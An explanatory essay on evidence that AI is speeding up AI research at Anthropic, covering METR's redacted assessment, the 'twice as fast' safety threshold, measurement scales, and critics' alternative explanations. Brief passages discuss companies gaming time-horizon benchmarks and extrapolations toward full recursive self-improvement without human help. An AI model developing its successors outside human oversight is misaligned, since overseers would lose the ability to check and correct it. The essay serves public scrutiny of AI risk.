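Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the unredacted report might not settle the question either.

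### Twice as fast on which scale?

The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a safety threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safety measures to its models' capabilities. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more computing or other inputs.

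The meaning of "twice as fast" depends on the scale. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary, calls a fall in the doubling time from 7 months to 3.5 "twice as fast in log space", which means twice as many doublings a year. The result is very different when measured in hours. Suppose an agent's horizon starts at ten hours and doubles every four months for two years, with a slope of 0.6.

| Measure (all figures invented) | Gain in first year | Gain in second year | Change in pace |
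|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of the horizon | 3 | 3 | None |
| Hours added to the horizon | 70 | 560 | 8 times as fast |
| Success rate on ten-hour tasks | 28 points | 15 points | About half as fast |

A steady doubling time therefore means that the horizon doubles at a constant rate but gains more hours with each doubling. If progress is measured in hours, this agent would cross a "twice as fast" threshold every four months, even if its developers changed nothing about how they work. It would never cross that threshold if progress were measured by its success rate on ten-hour tasks.

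A point on a capability index is more like a doubling of the horizon than an added hour, since index scores have risen in a fairly straight line while horizons grew exponentially. Points are not a natural unit either, because the number separating two models depends on the assumption that a model's score on each benchmark follows a logistic curve as its capability rises. If the scale is stretched at the top, steady progress would look like acceleration.

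A different measure could easily change the verdict. If horizons were doubling about every four months before October 2025, progress twice as fast would mean a doubling every two months. METR's latest software estimate is much slower than that, although it covers public models from many companies and cannot rule out a recent change at one of them. The index for all developers also falls well short of a twofold speedup.

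Even on AECI, the evidence is too imprecise to distinguish a factor just below two from one just above it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report gave a central estimate just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a true value above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

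Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. That reading is reasonable because the policy requires only an expected doubling and a plausible cause. It is weakest on the word "overall", because METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and research also includes work that is hard to specify. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

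### Why a doubling may need a tenfold boost

Cotra argues that AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace of progress. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. If each contributed half of past progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must supply the whole increase, so they have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms contributed two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

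Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, using a standard economic formula in which progress is proportional to the square root of each. With no extra computing, improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps tenfold.

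Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold. Their agreement with Cotra's estimate is encouraging but not strong support, because people can misjudge their own productivity and the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. The boost would have to be larger if experiments depended more on computing than on labour, and could be smaller if METR's doubling came partly from other causes.

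### Tasks that need judgment

METR has started to test some of the research skills that automatic scoring misses. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) evaluated it on five tasks over ten business days. One was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a restricted budget, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR did not design the evaluation to check compliance with Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

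Kinniment and colleagues' November capability update added more open-ended work, including the evaluation-design task mentioned earlier. METR rates the newest models as borderline on that task and earlier ones as clearly below its standard. Its researchers found none of the designs useful, perhaps because a design could come close to an acceptable standard and still not be worth using. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

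These results show improvement, but they don't give a horizon. A researcher may need only an hour to see that an evaluation measures the wrong thing, while agents that can write code for days miss the fault. In such cases, how long a job takes a person is a bad guide to whether agents can do it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short. He added that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

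### The argument over alarm

Critics of horizon-based forecasts think that benchmark results are weak evidence about real work. Naam also compares horizons in companies' own work with those in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. At 80% success, the scenario's horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 114 times as long as Google's. In OpenAI's figures for delegated tasks, agents also fail more than half of the jobs that take a person a few hours.

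Those who are more worried reply that tests can also understate capability, as AISI's deliberately do by limiting tokens. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger models than they release and run them with far more computing power. This is a weak answer to Naam, whose figures come from inside the companies. A better answer is that an 80% success rate is the wrong threshold for dangers that allow many easy attempts. An agent too unreliable to replace an employee may still be good enough for an attacker who can discard its failures.

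*How to game the METR plot* argues that companies can lengthen horizons by training on a few kinds of task, mainly cybersecurity and machine learning. It counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models. This is a good reason to doubt that a longer horizon means broader ability. But training on these tasks probably does make models better at cyberattacks and AI research, so the argument is less reassuring about those capabilities.

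People disagree most sharply about what caused Anthropic's acceleration. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI assistance then, because agents were too weak. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025. Each company may therefore have had a single speed-up from large-scale reasoning training.

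In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had earlier listed other explanations for the change, including that Anthropic was catching up after lagging on the index or had made an unusually large jump in training compute. At the time, Todd did not think AI was making researchers productive enough to explain it.

METR partly agrees with the critics, since it accepts that other factors influenced the break in late 2025. It disagrees about why the faster pace has continued, and it had access to evidence they lacked. Future data should help to separate the explanations. A one-time improvement in training would put progress on a steeper but straight line, while growing automation should make the line bend upwards again unless new ideas become harder to find as quickly as automation grows.

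Mowshowitz and Cotra expect the trend to bend. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Critics can answer that agents' poor judgment may be such a bottleneck, and that a naive extrapolation ignores it. Mowshowitz accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet an obstacle. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks, and Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report.
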